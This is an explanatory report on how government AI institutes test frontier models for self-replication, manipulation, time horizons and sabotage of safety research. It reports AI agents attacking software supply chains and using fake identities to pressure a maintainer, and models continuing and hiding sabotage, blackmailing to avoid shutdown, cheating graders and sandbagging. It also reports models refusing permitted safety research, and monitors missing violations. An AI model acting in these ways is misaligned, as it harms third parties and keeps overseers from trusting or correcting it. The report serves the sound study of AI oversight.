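# How governments test AI models for autonomy, manipulation and influence over human decisions

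## What is tested and who does the testing

Since late 2023, several governments have set up bodies that test artificial intelligence models, often before their public release. These bodies focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, including those behind the best-known chatbots. Much of the testing covers hacking and biological or chemical weapons. A large share of the rest covers autonomy, which has two different meanings in this field.

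Autonomy can mean a model's ability to complete long tasks without human help or a person's ability to decide for themselves. *Our Research Agenda*, the work plan of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, covers both. AISI's "Autonomous Systems" research studies models that might take harmful action without meaningful human oversight. Its "Human Influence" research studies models that might manipulate or subtly steer people, and so "erode individual autonomy". A model may have one of these capabilities without the other. For example, a coding model that works unaided for a day may be poor at conversation, while a companion chatbot with no access to tools may still strongly influence the people who confide in it.

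Governments have reason to test for both autonomy and influence because people are handing more tasks and more decisions to the same systems. The risks can also combine, since a model that lacks a password or a permission can sometimes get it from a person who has one. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on AISI's research, Gausen (2025) described influence over people as a link in longer chains of events. Such a chain could end with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaving the developer's servers, or with humans losing control of the model.

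In July 2026, AI agents (models connected to tools so that they can carry out multi-step tasks) took unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations during a routine hacking test, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported that agents had tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and had created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer.

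### Capability, propensity and efficacy

Capability is what a model can do when someone asks it to and gives it the means. AISI, for instance, tests whether agents can pass the identity checks for a financial service or buy computing power from a cloud provider, since a model might need to do both to copy itself across the internet. An agent that succeeds can do these things on request, but the result doesn't establish whether it would ever do them on its own initiative.

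Results of this kind are often reported as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. All such scores depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools and repeated attempts to get a model's best performance. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarizes two years of testing, acknowledges that the institute may be underestimating what models can do, partly because its staff often cannot train a model further for the task and do not always build custom tools for it. A capability score is therefore better read as a lower bound on what a model can do.

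Propensity is how often a model does something in a given setting, including when nobody has asked for it. An agent that began copying itself during an unrelated job would be showing a propensity. A model can be capable of something without showing a propensity for it. Success on AISI's copying tasks rose steeply up to 2025, but at that point the staff had no evidence of a model attempting to copy itself unprompted. Propensity is also harder to measure than capability, because the behaviour may be rare and some models recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model might also sandbag, meaning underperform on purpose. Sandbagging is itself a propensity, but it makes capability tests unreliable because the results look the same as if the model lacked the skill.

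Efficacy is how far a model's words change what real people believe or do, so it can't be measured from the model's output alone. One way to measure it is to have participants rate a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it with a chatbot and rate it again, then compare their average change with that of people who had no such discussion. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured both propensity and efficacy, and found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether they succeeded. Developers therefore can't reliably estimate a model's effect on people before release by counting tactics in transcripts.

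### Where persuasion turns into manipulation

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs or actions through communication. Manipulation is unfair persuasion, which works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they can assess. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) illustrates the difference with two models that advise on a health decision. One gives the person facts that help them choose, while the other uses fear to push them into a choice that harms them.

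Akbulut and colleagues add that manipulation is wrong even when it fails, because it tries to bypass a person's reasoning, which they call process harm. Outcome harm is the damage done if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. EU law is mainly concerned with outcome harm.

King's two cases are easy because the method and the result match in each. A harder case would be a chatbot that changes someone's mind about immigration policy by making thirty relevant claims in ten minutes, five of them false, without flattery or appeals to fear. This is plausible because researchers at the AI Security Institute found that the techniques that make models more persuasive also make them less accurate.

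The person weighed the reasons the model gave, as in an honest argument, but nobody can check thirty claims in ten minutes, so the person had no real chance to weigh the false ones. Akbulut and colleagues count misrepresentation as manipulation when it serves to circumvent informed reasoning, and they describe the process as deliberate. Whether this conversation counts as manipulation therefore depends on whether the falsehoods were deliberate. That question can be answered for a human speaker but perhaps not for a model, which may have produced five false claims only because it had run out of true ones. Definitions of persuasion and deception often rest on intention and belief, which are hard to apply to language models. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of the research, leaves this difficulty unresolved.

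A tester could instead look for the intention in an operator who tells the model to include as many facts as possible, knowing that accuracy will suffer. That would settle some cases, but not those in which nobody knew. It is probably more practical to leave open whether the case counts as manipulation and record how far the person's view moved and what share of the claims were true. Akbulut and colleagues similarly call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy, since a change of belief after a conversation may come from fair arguments as well as from tricks. The two numbers do not show whether the false claims changed the person's view. To find that out, an experimenter would have to run the conversation again without those claims.

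### How AISI defines and measures influence

AISI's researchers use the concept of influence, which is broader than persuasion. Gausen defines it as an AI system getting people to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. This includes even a correct answer to a question about train times. Researchers can use the definition to decide what to measure, but not to decide whether the influence is bad.

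Gausen divides the ability to influence people into three capabilities. Deception is deliberately and strategically misinforming a user. Persuasion, in a narrower sense than usual, is directly convincing users to adopt a belief or take an action. Relationship-seeking is producing output that encourages users to treat the model as a social partner, for example by mirroring their emotions. In practice these mix, since a chatbot may lie to persuade someone or draw on weeks of friendly talk to argue more effectively. AISI's research agenda also lists "imperceptible influence", the subtle steering of users for commercial or political ends. Gausen has no separate category for it, and it is presumably the hardest kind to study, since the people affected cannot report it.

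Gausen lists five ways of measuring influence, in rising order of cost and complexity:

1. Refusal benchmarks. Testers give a model a fixed set of requests that call for influencing someone, and count how often it declines.
2. Multi-turn automated evaluations. The model converses with a simulated user, a second AI model that plays the human, and testers watch for attempts at influence as the conversation goes on.
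3. Red teaming. Experts try to provoke the behaviour, as an adversary would.
4. Usage monitoring. Analysts study logs of real conversations after the model's release.
5. Randomised controlled trials, in which real people talk to AI systems under controlled conditions.

Refusal benchmarks and automated conversations are the most common tests because testers can rerun them regularly. They cover only the model's side of the exchange. Whether an argument persuades someone also depends on who they are, what they already believed, how long the contact lasts and the setting. For this reason, Gausen calls trials on people the "gold standard".

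The more expensive methods are not always better. Usage logs show people dealing with their own affairs, which trials can only imitate, but the logs have no comparison group. Trials have one but are less realistic, and King cautions that behaviour in DeepMind's experiments does not necessarily predict behaviour outside them. Experimenters also may not do participants real harm, so they study low-stakes versions of the harms that worry governments. Simulated users are doubtful substitutes for people, but testers can expose them to any kind of harm.

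### How to read a trial

"Otherwise would not have" refers to what would have happened without the AI, which researchers can estimate with a randomised controlled trial. They randomly assign people either to discuss a political issue with a chatbot or to join a control group that does not. Because assignment is random, the groups are alike on average in age, education, stubbornness and everything else. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the chatbot.

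What a trial measures depends on what its control group does. With an active control, the comparison group also talks to a chatbot, but about something unrelated to the outcome, which cancels out any effect of simply chatting with a machine. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave their control group information cards slanted towards one option, as the chatbot was, so their results show what a conversation adds beyond slanted reading material. This is a harder test than a comparison with no information, so a five-point effect in one design is not equivalent to a five-point effect in the other.

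Researchers usually report effects in percentage points, which are differences between percentages. An increase in support for a policy from 40% to 50% is ten percentage points, even though the number of supporters has grown by 25%. Researchers also use percentage points for movement along a scale from 0 to 100.

Since a trial includes only some of the people it is meant to represent, its result comes with a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true effect. The usual level is 95%, which means that if researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true effect.

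In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 people in each group, the chatbot group ends up 8 points higher, and individual answers have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 25 points. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(25²/1000 + 25²/1000), or about 2.2, so the interval runs from 5.8 to 10.2. With 100 people in each group, the margin grows to about 6.9 and the interval runs from roughly 1 to 15. In that case the chatbot probably had an effect, but it could be trivial or large. If the interval includes zero, the chatbot may have had no effect. Trials that compare many models need enough people for every comparison, which is why AISI's largest persuasion study had about 77,000 participants.

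### The public bodies

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and says it has more than 100 technical staff. It has tested frontier models since November 2023 and studied more than 30 of them in its first two years. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the commerce secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The centre is now officially the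 Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its published evaluations carry the older initials.

CAISI does pre-deployment testing under voluntary agreements in which developers give it access to models before their public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The official description of CAISI's work, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives priority to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and mentions influence over people only as foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That remit and budget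 help explain why the large official experiments on persuasion are British.

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, whereas AISI is a research body and CAISI relies on developers' consent. The Commission's voluntary code of practice for such models, published in 2025, covers harmful manipulation.

Institutes of this kind also compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. According to NIST, CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss good practice and open questions in automated evaluation. Some countries also cooperate directly. In 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart, and the UK and German governments issued a joint statement on working together.

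## Task tests of whether a model can act without human help

In a task test, evaluators give an agent a job, leave it to work alone and then check whether it succeeded. AISI published its first results on agents in May 2024 and has used task tests ever since.

### How a task test works

Testers first set up a sandbox, a computer closed off from the outside world so that the agent can't cause harm. They give the agent a written goal, such as opening an account with a cloud-computing provider, and tools for reaching it, such as a command line. If the task involves an outside service, AISI uses a simulated copy where it can.

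The agent then works in a loop. The model writes a command, the software around it (the scaffold) runs it and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. The loop ends when the agent submits its work or runs out of time or tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A program then scores the work, for example by checking whether the account exists.

Isolating the test computer is difficult. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that its engineers had tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite their countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred one human operator's identity and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. OpenClaw only gathered information, but other agents later acted on real systems outside their test environments.

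Automatic scoring makes a test easy to repeat, but it only works for jobs whose results a program can check. An agent may also get full marks by satisfying the check without doing the job. AISI's staff found cheating in all of their hacking tests. At METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, people review suspicious-looking runs and correct the scores, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

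The same model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task, usually ten times per model at AISI and six at METR. They can then report the average success rate or pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10. A model that fails about 14 times out of 15 (p = 6.7%) would therefore have a pass@10 of 50%. Pass@10 matters more when an agent can retry unnoticed, and the average matters more when a failed attempt would set off an alarm and might prevent another.

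Many tests also need an estimate of how long each task takes a person. METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to attempt most of its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For times of one hour and four hours, for example, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. AISI relies on experts' estimates instead, which cost less but are informed guesses. Neither method shows how fast someone works on a project they know well. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

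### Elicitation and joint tests

To elicit the model's abilities, METR's staff first choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set of tasks. They then run the real test on a separate, larger set. If they tuned the agent on the test tasks, the score would partly reflect their own knowledge of the answers.

Elicitation can change results considerably. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the scaffold for a leading model and raised its success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The institute's best scaffold needed about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate. On SWE-bench, a public set of software-engineering problems, the best scaffolds built by outsiders raised average success by almost 40% in late 2024, although this gain has since shrunk.

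Test results also depend on how many tokens an agent is allowed to use. In a 2026 post, *More compute, more capability*, the AI Security Institute reported that raising the usual limits changed both how capable agents appeared and how quickly frontier models appeared to improve. The second effect is the bigger problem for a government that follows trends, because a fixed limit will hide part of newer models' progress if they make better use of extra computing power.

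Two institutes can therefore get different scores from the same model, which is one reason to test together. The UK and US institutes agreed to do so in April 2024, and that year they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they worked together to assess the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

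The international network of institutes ran a joint exercise on testing agents in July 2025, with tasks on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. It studied methods more than scores. That was sensible to do first, because if each country chooses its own tools, token limits and graders, the results depend as much on those choices as on the models.

### RepliBench

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, tests how close models are to being able to copy themselves across the internet without human help. AISI's researchers designed it with a version of fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts from a feared event and works backwards to everything that would have to happen first. They kept dividing each requirement into smaller ones until they reached skills they could test. This produced 20 families of tasks, many with easier and harder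 variants. (The announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 86 in one place and 65 in another.) The families fall into four domains:

- Obtaining weights: the agent tries to copy a model's weights out of a controlled environment, against security measures of varying strength.
- Obtaining resources: it tries to acquire the money or computing power that new copies would need.
- Replicating onto compute: it tries to install a working copy on other machines. One family also checks whether the copy can repeat the process.
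- Persistence: it tries to keep its access to the new machines and to avoid coming back under human control.

AISI tested seven frontier models, and none could do everything that replication would require. The best model had a pass@10 above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, but on the hardest variants it reached that level in only nine.

The models did best on tasks with well-defined interfaces. They could navigate a cloud provider's website, rent a machine of the right size and handle cryptocurrency payments. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, but struggled to set up a lasting deployment from scratch and to get past the more realistic protections on model weights. They failed completely at a simulated version of the identity checks that financial services use, though the researchers expected this to improve soon because better image generators had come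 out since the test.

Some failures had little to do with skill. Some models claimed to have finished tasks without taking any action, or stopped early despite instructions to continue. Others identified the environment as simulated and refused to go on, or skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious. All of these count as failures in the score, so researchers have to read the transcripts to see which ones reflect a lack of ability. They also have to consider whether a model underperformed on purpose, which is known as sandbagging.

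### Why passing every part does not prove the whole

AISI claims only that if replication requires every component in RepliBench, a model that can't do one of them probably can't replicate. Developers can use such a failure in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They would argue that the model is safe because it can't replicate.

Passing a test of each stage doesn't show that a model could complete a real attempt, as AISI acknowledges. A real attempt would require completing the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If an agent succeeds at each of the four stages 60% of the time, and the stages are independent, it completes all four only 0.6^4, or 13%, of the time. The true figure could be higher, since a good agent may recover from a failure, or lower, since a small mistake at one stage may ruin the next. Testing the stages separately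 can't show which. The tests are also easier than a real attempt, because AISI simplified the tasks and simulated services lack the defenses a real company might use.

Even the reassuring inference holds only "under the model we are considering", as AISI puts it, meaning that the fault tree must include every practical route. For example, AISI considers the identity check a significant barrier for an agent "without human enablers", but an agent that could persuade or pay a person to pass the check would not need to pass it itself. If a model's weights are already public, the first domain is irrelevant because anyone can download them.

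A benchmark like this therefore becomes less useful as models improve. Failure is evidence of safety, but once models start to pass, that evidence is gone, and passing the separate tasks doesn't show that a model could complete the whole process. The natural next step is an end-to-end test in a realistic setting with real security measures. AISI named this as future work in 2025 and warned that the complexity of real systems would make it difficult.

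### The growth in scores up to 2025

The AI Security Institute tracked 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations and found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%, though they still did better at the early stages, getting computing power and money, than at installing copies and keeping them running. These are success rates on a subset of the evaluations, so they can't be compared directly with the pass@10 figures above.

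RepliBench is one of a wider set of autonomy tests, which also cover simplified AI research and the general skills an agent would need before it could do anything dangerous. On well-specified software tasks that take an expert at least an hour, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and over 40% of the time by mid-2025.

Those figures are now out of date, since AISI's trends report only covers models released up to October 2025. Percentage scores can show a rise from 5% to 60%, but once several models are close to 100%, the test can't distinguish between them and the testers have to write harder tasks. The new scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

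### The time horizon

METR's answer is to put all tasks on one scale, the time they take a skilled person. For each model, METR's analysts plot success against the human time for each task and fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near 100% on short tasks to near 0% on long ones. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve uses the logarithm of the human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. The formula can be written as

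p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance of success is exactly one half.

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour, since 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.8. The 80% horizon is more useful to someone who needs reliable work. However, METR (2026) notes as a limitation that the two horizons are not independent measurements. If a model improves only on very long tasks, its curve becomes flatter, which implies less success on short tasks. Its 80% horizon can therefore fall even though it does no worse on any task.

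The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time the tasks take people. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The agent's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

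Governments care about the doubling time, d, because it determines what they should prepare for. If the horizon is h₀ today, it will be h₀ × 2^(m/d) after m months. A one-hour horizon that doubles every eight months reaches four hours, or half a working day for one person, after sixteen months. If it doubles every 3.6 months instead, it reaches about 22 hours, or nearly three working days, in the same period.

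AISI estimated the eight-month doubling time by applying METR's method to its own hacking tasks, and reported it as an upper bound in the trends report. By April 2026 its estimate was four months, according to technology reporter Quinn's account of an open letter from British ministers to businesses. AISI wrote in a May blog post that the doubling had sped up over time and that recent models had exceeded the earlier trends. These estimates cover a narrow set of hacking tasks, so they are indirect evidence about whether agents have become better at copying themselves or doing research.

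METR (2026) estimated the faster rate, a doubling time of 109 days (about 3.6 months) since 2024, using its original set of tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Their update of METR's work added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones and tasks that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

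### How firm the estimates are

METR needed longer tasks because models could complete almost all of its old ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) discussed an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the set had few very long tasks and that the human completion times for these were more often guesses. When a model completes nearly every task, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate falls. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

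The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. METR reported that when it enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. This made the trend steeper, shortening the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Starting from one hour, sixteen months of growth gives about 22 hours at the first rate and about 44 at the second. The choice of tasks alone can thus double a forecast, though both figures are far above the four hours that an eight-month doubling time implies.

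*How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the measure, found only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon noticeably. Most of those tasks were hacking contests and machine-learning problems, which developers already train their models to do, so the horizon could grow faster than general ability. METR later found similar exponential growth in other fields, which partly answers this objection, though the length of task that models could manage differed greatly between fields.

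A harder problem is that test tasks have a clear goal, contain all the necessary information and end in something a program can score, while most jobs involve other people and a good deal of unwritten knowledge. METR found in its own studies that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when their work was judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests. The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

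Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work by comparing horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Extrapolation may explain some of the difference, since METR had not measured those horizons directly, but it probably doesn't explain all of a gap this large. The gap is also consistent with METR's own findings on messy work.

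A task score can therefore understate what a model can do on the test tasks, because elicitation was weak, and overstate what it would achieve in an ordinary office or on a defended network, because the tasks were clean. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. The trend is probably more trustworthy than any single horizon, because a constant bias affects every point equally. But the bias may not be constant, and Naam argues that the gap is growing.

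### AI that does AI research

By late 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) was most concerned about AI systems taking over AI research itself. Its *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, calls this "AI R&D automation". Agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and on some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. If AI systems took over all of this work and each generation built the next without human help, the result would be recursive self-improvement.

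Faster progress in AI capabilities would affect every kind of test in this field. The primer warns that capabilities might advance faster than anyone could measure them or develop safeguards, though it also gives reasons progress could slow.

The AI Security Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote in their four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November 2026, that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of this speeding up development. They called it highly uncertain how far the process would go. They also believed, again with high uncertainty, that if nothing changes, AI may improve faster than people's means of supervising and controlling it. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*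 (Byrne, 2026).

Much of the letter's evidence comes from the companies. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary, gives the main figures. For each day they work, OpenAI researchers direct an average of nearly six eight-hour days of agent work, up from half a day at the start of the year. Without human help, the agents complete almost half of the research tasks that take several hours. Anthropic reported that AI models lead 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

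These numbers measure how much work the companies delegate, which a task test can't do. They are weaker evidence of how much faster research has become. An agent may spend eight hours on an experiment that a person would have skipped, and "leading" a piece of research could mean several things. The time horizon doesn't measure the research speed-up either. METR notes that calculating the speed-up from it would require knowing how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for agents and checking their work.

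METR tried to estimate the speed-up directly, using internal information from Anthropic. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. More than half of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The letter to Burnham cites METR's estimate, so one of the British government's main figures on the subject is based on evidence that the public can't see.

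The letter also deals with supervision. According to ai-monitor, about 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform, and people read only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that an automated monitor flags. When testers had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra look for known rule violations by another model, it missed 19% of them, and 51% when it could also see the other model's written reasoning. AISI said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

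Task tests can also come too late. Companies use their strongest models internally for months before any outside body gets access to them, and may never release some of them. A test shortly before release can still inform the decision to release, but by then the model may already have spent months helping to build its successor.

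## Tests of what models choose to do, and whether they behave differently when tested

Testers also measure propensity, or what a model tends to do without being asked, which task tests don't show. They put the model in a situation where it could do something its users wouldn't want, and count how often it does.

### How a scenario test works

Testers give the model a believable job, such as helping with experiments at an AI company, that includes a conflict or temptation. For example, the experiments might aim to make the model less protective of its own existence. The testers don't tell the model to misbehave. They run many versions of the scenario and report the share of runs in which the model did something unwanted.

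These runs are harder to judge than task tests. A program can check whether an agent opened an account, but weak research may be sabotage, an honest mistake or a reasonable compromise. AISI has a second AI model grade each transcript, using notes on what good work and sabotage would look like in that scenario. People then review transcripts the grader flagged.

AISI often simulates the whole situation with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model, the evaluator, plays the human users and invents the results of the tested model's commands. The evaluator can easily reveal that the situation is a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) reported in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that the evaluator in the standard version of Petri could invent suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. They therefore built a detailed imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding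 agent, as it might run inside the company.

The evaluator can also rewind a conversation and try a different approach, which it often does when the tested model refuses or mentions a possible test. One run can therefore have several branches, and the same transcripts can give quite different rates of suspicion depending on how researchers count the branches. Suppose a model mentions a test in the first of two branches but not in the second. The run counts as one suspicious run if a mention in any branch is enough, as zero if researchers check only the last branch, and as half if they average the two.

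### Tests for sabotage of safety research

Alignment means an AI system reliably follows the goals people intend for it. In its main published alignment tests, AISI looks for one failure, sabotage of AI safety research. A model that secretly did this research badly could leave later models with faults that are hard to find.

In November 2025 the AI Security Institute described tests of three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The full report by Souly and colleagues also covers OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers built each scenario from four choices: the purpose of the research, the method, whether the research would change the tested model or a different one, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. In one combination, a model working alone has to write training data that will reduce self-preservation in a model that shares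 its name. It can sabotage the project by writing data that won't work.

The researchers confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models. The grader flagged a small share of runs, but every flagged run that people checked was a false alarm, mostly because the model had a defensible reason for a less than ideal choice. The result is more impressive because the testers had instructed the evaluator to "get the target model to sneakily sabotage the task". But the researchers had no confirmed examples of sabotage to tune the grader on, so it's hard to know how much it would miss.

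Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 did frequently refuse to help with the research. Sometimes they objected to its purpose, for example because they thought models should be able to report wrongdoing. At other times they objected to an AI system taking part in its own training without human approval. The purpose of the research mattered most, and threatening to replace the model made no overall difference. AISI's staff also saw this behaviour in their own work, when Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format text describing the test scenarios. An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage, because the user knows to get the work done another way.

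AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, an April 2026 post, covers four newer Anthropic models: Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The suite had grown to 297 scenarios, and the model worked alone in all of them. AISI again found no spontaneous sabotage. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused.

AISI also added a continuation test, which gives the model a work history containing the start of a sabotage attempt. The testers record whether the model reports and corrects the problem or continues the sabotage. Opus 4.7 never actively continued it, but Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Mythos Preview 7%. Mythos Preview was also much more likely to hide the sabotage. When it continued from a history that included reasoning about sabotage, its private reasoning didn't match what it told the user 65% of the time, compared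 with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and AISI doesn't know why.

AISI considers tests of whether a model continues earlier sabotage to be less direct evidence than tests for spontaneous sabotage, because models may never encounter a history of sabotage in real use. This could happen when one agent takes over another's work. Nobody yet knows whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to start it.

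### Tests that found misconduct

In other scenarios, models have clearly misbehaved. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presented case studies of frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud, among other failures. One of the researchers works at AISI. Their 2025 report included experimental scenarios in which models would blackmail a user to avoid a shutdown. Case studies like these show that a behaviour can occur, but not how common it would be in ordinary work.

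Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave the model a hacking test to complete and recorded whether it carried out supply-chain attacks on targets outside the test's limits. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model did this more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that it created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the 29.2% rate describes what the model attempts, not what the public product would allow.

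OpenAI reported the opposite trend in Astra's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety. OpenAI wrote that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation that used more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Both results can be correct, because a model's rate of misbehaviour depends on the setting. OpenAI simulated its own coding work, while AISI simulated hacking tests without filters. In April 2026 AISI published work on how features of the environment affect whether models act against users' intentions, which may eventually help explain such differences.

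### What 300 clean runs can prove

Several of AISI's most important results are zeros. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 300 runs. If its true rate of misbehaviour is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no case at all is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The test therefore can't rule out a rate of just under 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives roughly this upper bound. AISI's 297 scenarios would give about the same bound if each counted as one independent run. But they recombine a limited number of research purposes and methods, so they probably provide less information than 297 unrelated situations would.

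One per cent of the 30,000 or so agents that work at once on Anthropic's internal platform would be 300 agents. Testers would need about 30,000 clean runs to bring the bound down to one in 10,000. The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every case. If it misses half of them, the 1% bound doubles to 2%.

Extra runs make the estimate more precise only for situations like those in the test. They can't show how the model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it.

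### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

One method is to search the transcripts for any mention of a test. Souly and colleagues had an AI model scan them and people check what it flagged. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases, and in 36.3% when it wrote out its reasoning first. The figures for the early Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. A mention doesn't show that a model had settled on that belief, since models often raised the possibility and later reasoned as if the situation were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but that doesn't prove much because AISI had no access to its reasoning.

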